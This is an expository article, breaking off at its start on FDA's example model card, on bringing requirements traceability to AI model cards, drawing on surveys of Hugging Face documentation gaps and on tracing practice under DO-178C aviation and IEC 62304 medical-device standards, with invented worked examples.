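# Requirements traceability for AI model cards

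## Model cards and what they leave out

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. Requirements traceability is an older engineering practice. Teams that build software for aircraft or medical devices keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Model cards normally come without such a record. Developers write them in ordinary prose, and readers have to trust that the statements are sound and that nothing important is missing.

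### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) in response to a series of embarrassing failures. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such errors tended to surface only after companies had deployed the systems. The paper proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups, equipment and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

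"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends breaking down test results by factors such as age and gender. In its example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, the "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". It considered it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading accounts of results, deliberate or not. It also accepted that developers might keep details of training data private. The format then spread through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and where the card is the text file at the top of each model's page.

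Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, arguing that a product usually combines several models with other software, so cards for the separate models do not fully describe what the product does. OpenAI later made a similar case to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), arguing that a system's effects depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. A system card is therefore like a model card, but longer, and also covers the product and the safeguards around the model.

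NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes how unevenly developers filled in early model cards. Meta's card for its first LLaMA language model broke down the training data by source, with percentages. For LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or dataset construction. NTIA noted that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", meaning that a reader who finds nothing on a subject cannot tell whether the developer is withholding something or never looked.

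### Four kinds of gap

Prose hides this problem well. Suppose that an insurer publishes the following card for Harbour, an invented model that answers customers' questions:

> Harbour answers questions about home insurance in English and Spanish. We trained it on our own policy documents and on licensed web text. In tests on 4,000 customer questions it gave the correct answer 91% of the time. Harbour does not reveal one customer's details to another. Like all language models it can make mistakes, and staff should review its answers.

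The passage gives a purpose, a data source, a score, an assurance about privacy and a caution, and most readers would think it complete. Suppose, though, that the insurer's log contains two evaluation runs. An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one version of a model, together with its settings and result. In the first run, Harbour answered 4,000 questions in English and got 91% right. In the second, it answered 600 questions in Spanish and got 64% right. The sentence about the 4,000 questions is accurate, but readers could not tell from it that there was a second run.

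The Spanish score is an unreported result, which is a recorded test result, data source or known limitation that the card does not mention. The privacy assurance is a claim, meaning one checkable statement about what the model does, does not do or was built from. Neither run tested whether Harbour leaks customers' details, so the claim has no evidence linked to it. That makes it an unsupported claim, though it may well be true.

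A missing topic is one that an outside list requires the card to cover but the card omits. For example, the outline by Mitchell and colleagues includes uses that fall outside the model's scope, and the Harbour card lists none. Finally, an unrecognised risk is a problem that appears in no card, log or list because nobody has thought of it or tested for it. For instance, some customers might paste in text from scanned letters, and Harbour might misread the sums of money in it without anyone having considered that possibility.

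### Trace links and the traceability matrix

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a claim and the evaluation run that supports it. A traceability matrix is a table or database of these links that shows which items have links and which have none. For two of Harbour's claims and its two runs it would look like this:

| Claim in the card | Evidence in the insurer's records | Finding |
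|---|---|---|
| Correct on 91% of customer questions | Run 1: 4,000 questions in English, 91% correct | Link in place |
| Does not reveal one customer's details to another | None | Unsupported claim |
| None | Run 2: 600 questions in Spanish, 64% correct | Unreported result |

Forward tracing starts from a claim and follows its links to the evidence. In the second row it finds no evidence, which shows that the claim is unsupported. Backward tracing starts from the evidence and looks for a matching claim. In the third row it finds none for the Spanish run, which an auditor who traces only forward would miss. In the first row, following the link shows that all 4,000 questions were in English, which a reader could not have learned from the card alone.

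The other two kinds of gap, missing topics and unrecognised risks, are harder to find. To find a missing topic, someone has to compare the card with an outside list. An unrecognised risk has no row because there is no item to enter on either side.

A real card would need a much longer table. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) split every sentence of 48 long cards from popular Hugging Face models into separate pieces of information. A large language model (LLM) drafted the lists, and two of the researchers corrected them by hand over three rounds. One sentence about the image generator Stable Diffusion became three statements: what type of model it is, what it can produce, and what input it accepts. The median card yielded 69 items. The researchers made the lists to check that software which rearranges cards had not dropped anything, but the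 lists also give a fair idea of how much checkable information a few pages of prose contain. The idea of bringing tracing to model cards dates back to at least 2022, when *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* appeared with "nudging and traceability" in its subtitle.

### How often cards leave things out

The usual baseline is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. It found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Environmental impact was the least common section, at 2.0%. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations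 and 47% had one on evaluation.

About 85% of the few environmental sections in that study appear to have come from model-building tools that both train the model and write part of its card. This is relevant to tracing because the figures reached the card where software recorded them automatically.

Later surveys give little reason to think the gaps have closed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information on bias and 32% specified a licence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers ran a tool that converts a repository's contents into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's data, licence and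 other components, and counted the fields the tool filled. Datasets appeared for 39.35% of the models, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. The figure for limitations is close to the 2022 figure, but the two are not strictly comparable because the earlier study counted only models that had cards, while the later one counted every model above the download threshold.

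This way of measuring can overstate or understate what model cards contain. Nearly every inventory in the same data had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text. The tool also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because people who read cards often find such statements. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

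*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. However, much of the safety text consisted of broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe what the developer had tested, which failures had occurred or under what conditions. Such warnings are a mild form of unsupported claim. Among these models, the thoroughness of the documentation was almost unrelated to the number of downloads but varied considerably by developer. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models above a threshold of training compute.

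Large developers publish far more, and assessing them requires a different kind of survey. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) first examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 headings, which makes the cards hard to search by keyword. The paper then assessed 50 models using a scorecard that gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks. For each item, a search service collected public documents, and three LLMs voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and child safety, losing 148, 124 and 116 of the 200 points available for each. The whole exercise cost under $3, but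 the scores reflect what a search service could find and how detailed three LLMs considered it, not whether the documents are accurate.

How many topics a model card leaves out depends heavily on the list used to check it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) derives 43 ethical requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Each requirement states something that the documentation should explain or provide. Five of the cards came from a pool that the earlier studies had praised, and together they covered 13 of the 43 requirements. The other five, from models that were trending in early 2025, covered 11. None of the ten explained how a user might interpret the model's predictions. Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. The original 2018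 template covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer could complete every section and still omit more than half of the requirements.

The survey that comes closest to studying tracing is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers test scores. It assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each included the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, it required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party reported on the same model and test, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. The corpus draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers'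 contributions, so some settings may exist in documents it doesn't include. Even so, a claim can be traced only to an evaluation run that is identifiable, and the public record seldom contains one.

Outside checks on the scores are also scarce. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

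All of these surveys use public material. They count empty sections, fields that hold only a placeholder, and topics covered too briefly. Searching more documents helps to a degree. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of 26 code-writing models, found evidence in linked documents that was missing from the cards. But a result that a developer has not published leaves no empty field to count. Chae and colleagues concede that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively, which a count of sections cannot detect. The Harbour card would do rather well in most of these surveys because it covers use, training data, evaluation and limitations, and it would score the same if the Spanish run had never taken place.

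## How airborne software is traced under DO-178C

Aircraft software comes with a much fuller record than most AI models do. Before a new aircraft can enter service, its maker has to satisfy a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the software is fit for its job. Makers usually do this by following DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*). RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard's first edition dates from 1982. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the FAA accepts the standard as a means of compliance under an advisory circular.

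DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements. It also describes activities for meeting them, but an applicant may choose other activities if the resulting evidence satisfies the objective (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*).

### From system requirements to test results

An invented example, a fuel monitor for a small twin-engined aircraft, shows what the chain of records contains. The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft decide that software should warn pilots when fuel runs low, and this becomes a system requirement. The software team turns it into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do: turn on a warning light when the fuel falls below 60 litres while an engine is running. Low-level requirements add the detail that a programmer needs to write the source code, such as how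 often to read the sensors. Testers then write test cases, which give the inputs and expected results, and test procedures, which give the steps for running the cases. Running the procedures produces the test results.

The 2011 edition added two sections on the purpose of linking these items. Section 5.5 covers requirements and code, and section 6.5 covers tests. The table below follows Pothon's account of these sections and uses examples from the fuel monitor.

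| Link between | Purpose | A gap it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements and high-level requirements | Check that the software requirements include everything assigned to software, and make any additions visible | The aircraft design calls for a low-fuel warning, but no software requirement mentions one |
| High-level and low-level requirements | Make the same check one step further down | The warning has a high-level requirement, but the detailed design omits it |
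| Low-level requirements and source code | Check that the code implements every requirement, and find code that implements none | The program estimates the remaining flight time, which no requirement mentions |
| Requirements and test cases | Check that every requirement has a test | No test case covers the warning |
| Test cases and test procedures | Check that every case has become part of a procedure | A tester designed a case but never wrote the script for it |
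| Test procedures and test results | Check that testers ran every procedure | The script exists, but there is no result |

Without links between test cases, procedures and results, a matrix could show a test for every requirement even if nobody had run some of the tests.

Section 11.21 defines these links as "trace data" and requires them to work in both directions. A project can record them in a table, a database or some other form. The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023) gives reviewers a yes-or-no question about each of the six links. Reviewers also have to confirm that the trace data are under configuration management, meaning that the project identifies and controls each version. A link to a test is of little use if nobody knows which version it refers to.

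NASA has a similar rule for its own software, and its *SWE-052* offers practical advice that would also suit an aircraft project. Each requirement should have a unique identifier and appear only once in the matrix. A requirement may need several tests, and a test may cover several requirements, but someone needs to investigate any empty cell. NASA also recommends making a named team member responsible for the matrix, because maintaining the links can take a lot of work.

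A link records only that two items belong together. Suppose the system requirement called for a warning at 90 litres and the software team wrote 60 by mistake. The two requirements would still be linked, and tracing in either direction would not reveal the error. DO-178C therefore has a separate objective that high-level requirements comply with system requirements, and reviewers have to compare the content of the two.

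### How the duty varies with the software level

The amount of tracing depends on how much harm a software failure could do. A separate system safety assessment, which examines the hazards of the whole aircraft, gives each piece of software a level from A to E. The numbers of objectives in this table come from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013).

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Required tracing |
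|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | The full chain, plus a check on the compiled code |
| B | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 69 | The full chain |
| C | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload | 63 | The full chain |
| D | A slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in workload | 26 | System requirements, high-level requirements and tests |
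| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The large drop between levels C and D is partly a concession to commercial software. The previous edition, DO-178B, required level D projects to produce low-level requirements and source code, but hardly any of its checks applied to them. The 2011 edition dropped those objectives for level D. Pothon explains that this made it easier to use off-the-shelf products whose vendors do not hand over source code or design documents. However, level D projects must still be able to regenerate their software from an archive, which is difficult without the source code. The official answer was that developers don't have to submit the code as evidence, though they may still need to have it. Pothon expected this to need further clarification.

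Level A software requires an additional step. When a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that the aircraft runs, it sometimes adds instructions that correspond to nothing in the source. Developers have to look for these additions and verify that they are correct.

Levels A and B also require independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists a dozen objectives from level C that need independent checking at level B, including compliance of the high-level requirements with the system requirements. None of them is a tracing objective, so at level B the engineer who recorded the links may also check them.

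### Requirements without a parent

Software teams often have to make decisions that the system requirements do not cover. For example, the system requirements might not specify what to do when the fuel sensor sends an impossible reading, such as a negative quantity. The software team then adds a requirement to ignore any reading outside the sensor's range and keep displaying the last valid one. This is a derived requirement, which specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements call for. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls the name peculiar because nobody derived these requirements from the level above.

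DO-178C allows a derived requirement to have no parent, but the developers have to record why it exists. For the fuel monitor, they might write that the sensor gives false readings for about a second whenever a pump starts. Without that note, a reviewer could not tell whether the team had added the requirement deliberately, forgotten to link it to a parent, or put in a feature that nobody wanted.

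The team must also send the requirement and the reason for it back to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft, including those who carry out the safety assessment. Ignoring bad readings could be dangerous, even though it seems harmless to the software team. If the sensor failed permanently, the display would go on showing the same quantity while the tank emptied. A safety engineer might accept the requirement for the first few seconds and insist on a failure message after that. The software team may not know enough about the rest of the aircraft to make this judgement.

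The 2011 edition changed the definition of a derived requirement to focus on what the requirement specifies, and Pothon notes that a requirement with a parent can now count as derived. Searching only among requirements without parents could therefore miss some. For example, the team might decide that the low-fuel light should go out after ten seconds if the pilot presses a button. That requirement has a parent, the low-fuel warning, but it adds behaviour that the parent doesn't include. The matrix would show a complete link, so the safety engineers would hear about the button only if someone on the software team recognised the requirement as derived.

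DO-178C also requires developers to send back derived requirements from the detailed design, not only those from the first round of requirements writing. In a typical example from NASA's guidance, designers split a program into several components and then need requirements for how the components communicate, even though no system requirement mentions the components.

### Structural coverage as a second check

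Unlike all of these checks, structural coverage does not depend on people recording the links properly, because it measures which code runs during tests written from the requirements. A common method, described by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, is to copy the source code and insert function calls that record the path the program takes. Testers run the requirements-based tests on this copy, and a coverage tool then lists any code that did not run.

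Only tests based on requirements count toward structural coverage. Otherwise, testers could reach 100% coverage by writing tests just to run the missed lines, without finding out why those lines were there. Robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs, must also be based on requirements. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), stresses that structural coverage analysis is not a form of testing. The analysis shows how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, while testing shows whether the software meets its requirements.

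Developers then have to account for each piece of code that did not run. There are four main explanations:

- **A missing test.** The fuel monitor's code for rejecting bad readings has one branch for readings that are too high and another for readings that are too low. If the tests used only high readings, the second branch would not run, and the testers would need to add a case.
- **A missing requirement.** The code does something useful that nobody wrote down. The team adds the requirement, treats it as derived if necessary, and writes a test for it.
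- **Dead code.** The code is there by mistake and the program can never run it. The team should remove it. The 2011 edition added a broader category, "extraneous code", which includes any code left in by mistake, whether or not it can run. Developers may leave extraneous code in the source files if they show that it is absent from the compiled program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.
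- **Deactivated code.** The code is there on purpose but should not run in this particular aircraft, perhaps because it serves an optional display. It must trace to a requirement, and the team has to plan for it from the start and design a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident.

In the case of the missing test, the matrix would have correctly shown that the requirement had a test. Coverage analysis helps show whether that test was thorough enough.

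The level also determines how much of the code has to run during testing. Level D software needs neither structural coverage analysis nor links to source code, the two checks that could find a function nobody asked for. Level C requires statement coverage, which means every statement runs at least once. Level B requires decision coverage, which means every decision produces each of its possible outcomes. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which testers must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

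The low-fuel warning illustrates the difference between levels B and A. The light should come on if the fuel is low *and* an engine is running. Suppose the programmer typed "or" by mistake. One test with low fuel and a running engine, and another with plenty of fuel and both engines off, would achieve decision coverage, and the faulty program would pass both. MC/DC would also require a test with low fuel and both engines off. The light would wrongly come on in that test, exposing the error.

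Holloway describes MC/DC as a compromise. The committee behind the previous edition wanted developers of level A software to test every logical expression fully, but recognised that covering every combination of conditions was impractical. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, while MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. The idea came from hardware testing, by way of three aircraft programmes. There is much less justification for the requirements at levels B and C. The official rationale Holloway quotes for statement coverage is that it was "deemed satisfactory".

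Coverage measurements can also miss problems between components. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski warns about tools that extract each function and test it in isolation. These tools work well for individual functions but do not show whether the functions pass data to each other correctly. From level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to analyse how well the tests exercised the connections between components.

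### Five requirements and two gaps

The complete fuel monitor has five requirements. This matrix combines the high-level and low-level requirements to keep the example short. It contains one requirement without a test and one function that no requirement calls for.

| Requirement | Function in the code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Show the fuel in each tank | Display fuel | T1 |
| R2: Warn when fuel is below 60 litres and an engine is running | Low-fuel warning | T2 |
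| R3: Warn when the tanks differ by more than 40 litres | Imbalance warning | T3 |
| R4: Ignore readings outside the sensor's range (derived) | Filter readings | T4 |
| R5: Record every warning in the maintenance log | Log warning | None |
| None | Estimate flight time | None |

Forward tracing from the requirements to the tests shows that R5 has no test. Structural coverage analysis would probably miss this. The low-fuel function calls the logging function each time it turns on the light, so T2 also runs the logging code, but T2 checks only the light. The program could log the wrong time or the wrong warning, and the coverage tool would still report that every statement in the logging function had run.

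Tracing backward from the code to the requirements finds the flight-time function only if someone has listed the functions from the code itself. An engineer who started with the five requirements and looked up the function for each would produce a matrix with five rows, none of them for the flight-time function. Structural coverage analysis finds the function in either case, because none of the four tests runs it. The team must then work out whether pilots need the estimate, the code is left over from an earlier product, or it belongs to an option that this aircraft does not have.

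Either check can miss the unwanted code. If an engineer mistakenly linked the flight-time function to R1 because both concern fuel, backward tracing would no longer find a problem, but coverage analysis would still show that the function had not run. If the links were accurate but the display function called the flight-time function at every screen update, T1 would make the unwanted code run. Coverage analysis would then miss it, but backward tracing would still find it. If both happened, neither check would find the problem, and a reviewer would have to read the code and notice that R1 does not cover flight time.

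The main reason for using both methods is that they fail for different reasons, so a mistake that makes one fail will often not affect the other. Neither would help with a requirement that nobody thought to write. If the fuel monitor needed to warn pilots about a leak, but no requirement mentioned leaks, there would be no empty cell in the matrix and no unexecuted code to reveal the omission.

### What the links are supposed to prove

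DO-178C contains few explanations of why its objectives are sufficient. In 2012 NASA and the FAA began a project to reconstruct the reasoning. Holloway and Graydon present the result as an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a conclusion about a system. They used the standard's own wording wherever possible and avoided guessing at reasons that the text did not support. Reviewers inside and outside the FAA examined the reconstruction, and nobody raised strong doubts about its faithfulness to the standard when it was presented publicly.

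For level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The argument has two premises: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the compiled program satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary, because a program could meet its high-level requirements and still do the wrong thing if those requirements misrepresented what the aircraft needed.

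To support the premise about high-level requirements, developers must show that these requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon could find no explanation of why these three are enough, so their reconstruction simply states that they are. They report that the committee members who wrote the 2011 edition broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why.

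Rushby, who separately reconstructed the argument for this part of the standard, gives tracing a clearer role. The high-level requirements should include everything in the system requirements and nothing else. In Rushby's version, the compliance review shows that nothing is missing or wrong, and tracing shows that nothing is extra. Rushby also tried replacing the tracing objective with the objective that the algorithms are accurate, and concluded that no amount of supporting evidence could make the resulting argument persuasive.

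Even so, the standard's wording does not quite fit this reading. The objective's title is that high-level requirements are traceable to system requirements, which suggests backward tracing. The text under it is about ensuring that developers turned the system requirements into high-level requirements, which is forward tracing. Rushby noticed the mismatch only by trying to write the argument down. Anyone adapting the method to another field would do well to state separately what each direction is meant to show.

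Holloway and Graydon put structural coverage and the low-level requirements in a second argument, about how much confidence to place in the evidence. Holloway had earlier explained the reasoning for coverage, which is that software can be correct even if the tests did not run every statement, but running every statement justifies more confidence that it is correct. All the differences between levels A and B turned out to concern confidence too.

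Both arguments are about whether the software is correct, but their conclusion is about safety. Holloway explains that the connection depends on assuming that the system requirements include everything necessary for safety. If they do, software that meets them will be safe enough. DO-178C leaves it to other processes to make sure the requirements are complete. If the fuel monitor's system requirement sets the warning at 60 litres when pilots need it at 90 to reach an airport, the software team can link, test and cover every line of code and still deliver a warning that comes too late.

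DO-178C expects the requirements, test results and other records to be complete. But Holloway and Graydon found no objective that specifically obliges developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete, so they had to list completeness as an assumption. They suggest that some projects may report needing far more effort than others to gain approval partly because assessors differ in how strictly they check the records.

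The arrangement had a good safety record when Holloway and Rushby assessed it. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In 2015 Rushby made a similar point about serious incidents, but added that investigators had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It is also impossible to tell from the safety record how much tracing contributed, because DO-178C projects do many other things at the same time.

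Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve a field in which software developers normally write their own requirements. AI developers are in much the same position with model cards. The company that trained the model usually also decides which claims the card will make, and no separate group of engineers tells it what the card should cover.

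## How medical-device software is traced from hazard to test

DO-178C leaves it to other engineers to make sure that the requirements include everything necessary for safety. IEC 62304, the main standard for medical-device software, gives the software team part of that job. Manufacturers use it with ISO 14971, which covers the risks of the whole device, and end up with two sets of trace links. One connects requirements with tests, much as in an aircraft project, and the other starts from the ways the device could hurt someone.

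ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a possible source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard. For example, a hospital pump might feed a strong painkiller into a patient's vein faster than the doctor prescribed. The drug is the hazard, the excessive flow is the hazardous situation, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. A risk control measure is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as an alarm, a valve or a limit built into the software.

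### The clauses behind the links

*Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, reviews the tracing rules in the standards. Under clause 5.1 of IEC 62304, the development plan must address tracing between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and any risk control measures in the software. Clause 5.2 requires the manufacturer to verify that the software requirements trace to system requirements "or other source". Clause 5.7 requires the manufacturer to verify tracing between test procedures and software requirements.

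Clause 7.3 covers the chain that starts from harm. The manufacturer must document links from the hazardous situation to the part of the software that could contribute to it, then to the specific cause, the risk control measure, and the verification of that measure. The words "as appropriate" leave some discretion. Clause 5.2.3 connects this chain to the other one by requiring manufacturers to include risk control measures among the software requirements, so programmers and testers treat them like any other requirement.

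ISO 14971 has a similar rule for the whole device. The manufacturer must keep a risk management file where a reader can find, for each identified hazard, the risk analysis, the controls, their verification and the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The software's safety class determines how much of this applies. The duties in this table follow OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, which lists the safety classes each clause applies to.

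| Class | When it applies | Tracing from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or protection outside the software keeps the risk acceptable | Not required, but the manufacturer must still write requirements, test the system and analyse changes for safety |
| B | The software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of non-serious injury | The full chain |
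| C | The software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | The full chain, plus a detailed design for each software unit and its interfaces |

When choosing a class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so well-written code doesn't justify a lower class, but protection outside the software can. For example, if a mechanical valve limited the pump's flow to a safe rate, the software might drop from class C to class A, although the manufacturer would still need the ISO 14971 analysis to show that the valve was enough.

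The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2006), amended in 2015, is still in force. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that follows the standard closely, reported in July 2026 that the committee had worked through almost 1,500 comments on a first draft of the second edition and was about to issue another draft. The institute expects no final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. The new edition would also cover health software that is not a medical device, such as fitness apps.

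### One hazard in an infusion pump

Suppose a nurse enters a rate of 2.5 millilitres per hour on a painkiller pump, and the program drops the decimal point because the nurse types quickly. The pump would run at 25 millilitres per hour, ten times the prescribed rate. To prevent this, the manufacturer decides that the pump must not start above a maximum rate set for each drug, which is 10 millilitres per hour for this painkiller.

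| Step | Entry for the pump | What an empty cell would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives the painkiller faster than prescribed | The pump has a limit that no recorded danger explains, so someone might later remove it |
| Software item | Rate-entry screen | Nobody has worked out which part of the software could contribute |
| Software cause | Fast typing makes the program drop the decimal point | The team suspects the screen but does not know what could go wrong in it |
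| Risk control measure | Refuse to start above the drug's maximum rate | The team knows about the fault, but nothing protects the patient from it |
| Software requirement | R12: Do not start if the rate for this drug is above 10 | The team agreed on the limit, but nobody told the programmers to build it |
| Verification | T12: Enter 25 and check that the pump refuses to start | Nobody has shown that the limit works |

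Some cells can legitimately be empty. If the control were a mechanical valve, there would be no software requirement, and the team should record why the cell is empty, as an aircraft team records the reason for a derived requirement.

A complete chain can still contain a poor control. If the doctor prescribed 0.5 and the pump read 5, the patient would again get ten times the dose, but the pump would start because the rate was below the maximum. ISO 14971 therefore requires manufacturers to judge the risk that remains after each control and to check whether the control creates a new hazardous situation. For example, a patient with a tolerance to the drug might need a rate of 12, which the pump would not deliver.

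Each cause of a hazard needs its own chain. The pump might also run too fast because of a faulty motor sensor, and a limit on the typed rate would not prevent that. If the team kept only one row for "painkiller flows too fast", the row would show a control and a passed test, and the team would not notice that the sensor fault had no control.

The links are also only as useful as the documents they connect. According to the Johner Institute, even some large companies write one version of their software requirements for auditors and another for developers, a practice it blames on the standard's confusing requirements clause. An auditor at such a company could follow every link and learn little about the software the developers built. Researchers who examined ten submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also found problems with the links in them.

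### Software from outside suppliers

Most devices contain some software that the manufacturer did not write. The IEC 62304 category "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) covers generally available software that was not developed for medical devices, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records.

A manufacturer usually cannot trace such software back to its original requirements, so the standard relies on other records. Manufacturers must identify each item by its title, supplier and exact version in every safety class. In classes B and C, they must also specify what they need the item to do and what hardware and software it needs to run. If its failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, clause 7.1.3 requires them to review any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version.

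Suppose the pump uses version 4.2 of a timer program, and the supplier lists 30 faults in it. In one, the clock jumps back to zero after 49 days without a restart. The pump uses this clock to control its motor, and a pump in intensive care might run for weeks. The team therefore adds the fault to the risk file as another possible cause of an overdose, along with a control and a test. Another fault affects only how dates appear in Arabic, and the team records why it cannot affect the flow. If the manufacturer later installs version 4.3, someone has to review that version's list, which may contain new faults.

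A missing or empty list is ambiguous, and a developer who builds on another company's AI model faces the same problem when that model's card lists no limitations.

According to Mc Caffery and colleagues, FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software requires a manufacturer that adds or changes such software to assess the effect on the device's safety and rate the consequences of each hazard, for instance as major, moderate or minor. The manufacturer must then provide links between the hazards, design requirements and test reports.

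### Faults known at release and faults found later

Manufacturers often release software with known faults that they have decided to tolerate. IEC 62304 requires them to document these "known residual anomalies" in every safety class, and to evaluate them in classes B and C. These records, together with the suppliers' fault lists, are the closest counterpart to a model card's limitations section.

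The entries in a device's list of known faults are much more specific than those in most model cards. One for the pump might state that in version 2.1 the screen shows the previous patient's total for up to five seconds after a restart, and explain why this is tolerable. The Harbour card's warning about mistakes doesn't mention a version or test, and no improvement would make it out of date. If the insurer kept a list of known faults, the 64% score in Spanish would belong on it, and an auditor could check whether the card mentioned it.

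After release, the manufacturer must collect feedback, write problem reports, investigate them and look for trends. Suppose a hospital reports that a pump accepted a rate of 25 for the painkiller. Investigators find that the pump kept the previous drug's higher limit because a nurse switched drugs without restarting it. The risk file does not include this cause, so the team adds it.

The repair could introduce a new hazard, so clause 7.4 requires the manufacturer to analyse whether a change affects safety and, in classes B and C, whether it interferes with existing controls. The safety analysis is required even in class A, since a change could make harmless software dangerous. For the pump, a programmer has to alter the code that stores the drug limits. That code is linked to R12 and T12, so the testers know to run T12 again. Many tracing tools prompt them by marking a suspect link, a trace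 link flagged for review because an item at one end has changed. Clause 8.2 requires an audit trail that connects each change request with the problem report and the approval.

It is hard to tell how much harm this tracing prevents. Mc Caffery and colleagues cite 78 recalls that the FDA attributed to software in the year to November 2010, more than four years after IEC 62304 came out. The figure does not show whether the manufacturers followed the standard or whether better links would have exposed the faults. In the same review, they found many rules requiring tracing but little advice on how to do it well.

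### FDA's example model card

Medical devices that use AI are among the few products for which a manufacturer might prepare both a risk management file and a model card. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell such a device. It contains an outline for a model card and a completed example. The card is optional, and FDA says manufacturers should not treat the outline as a template.

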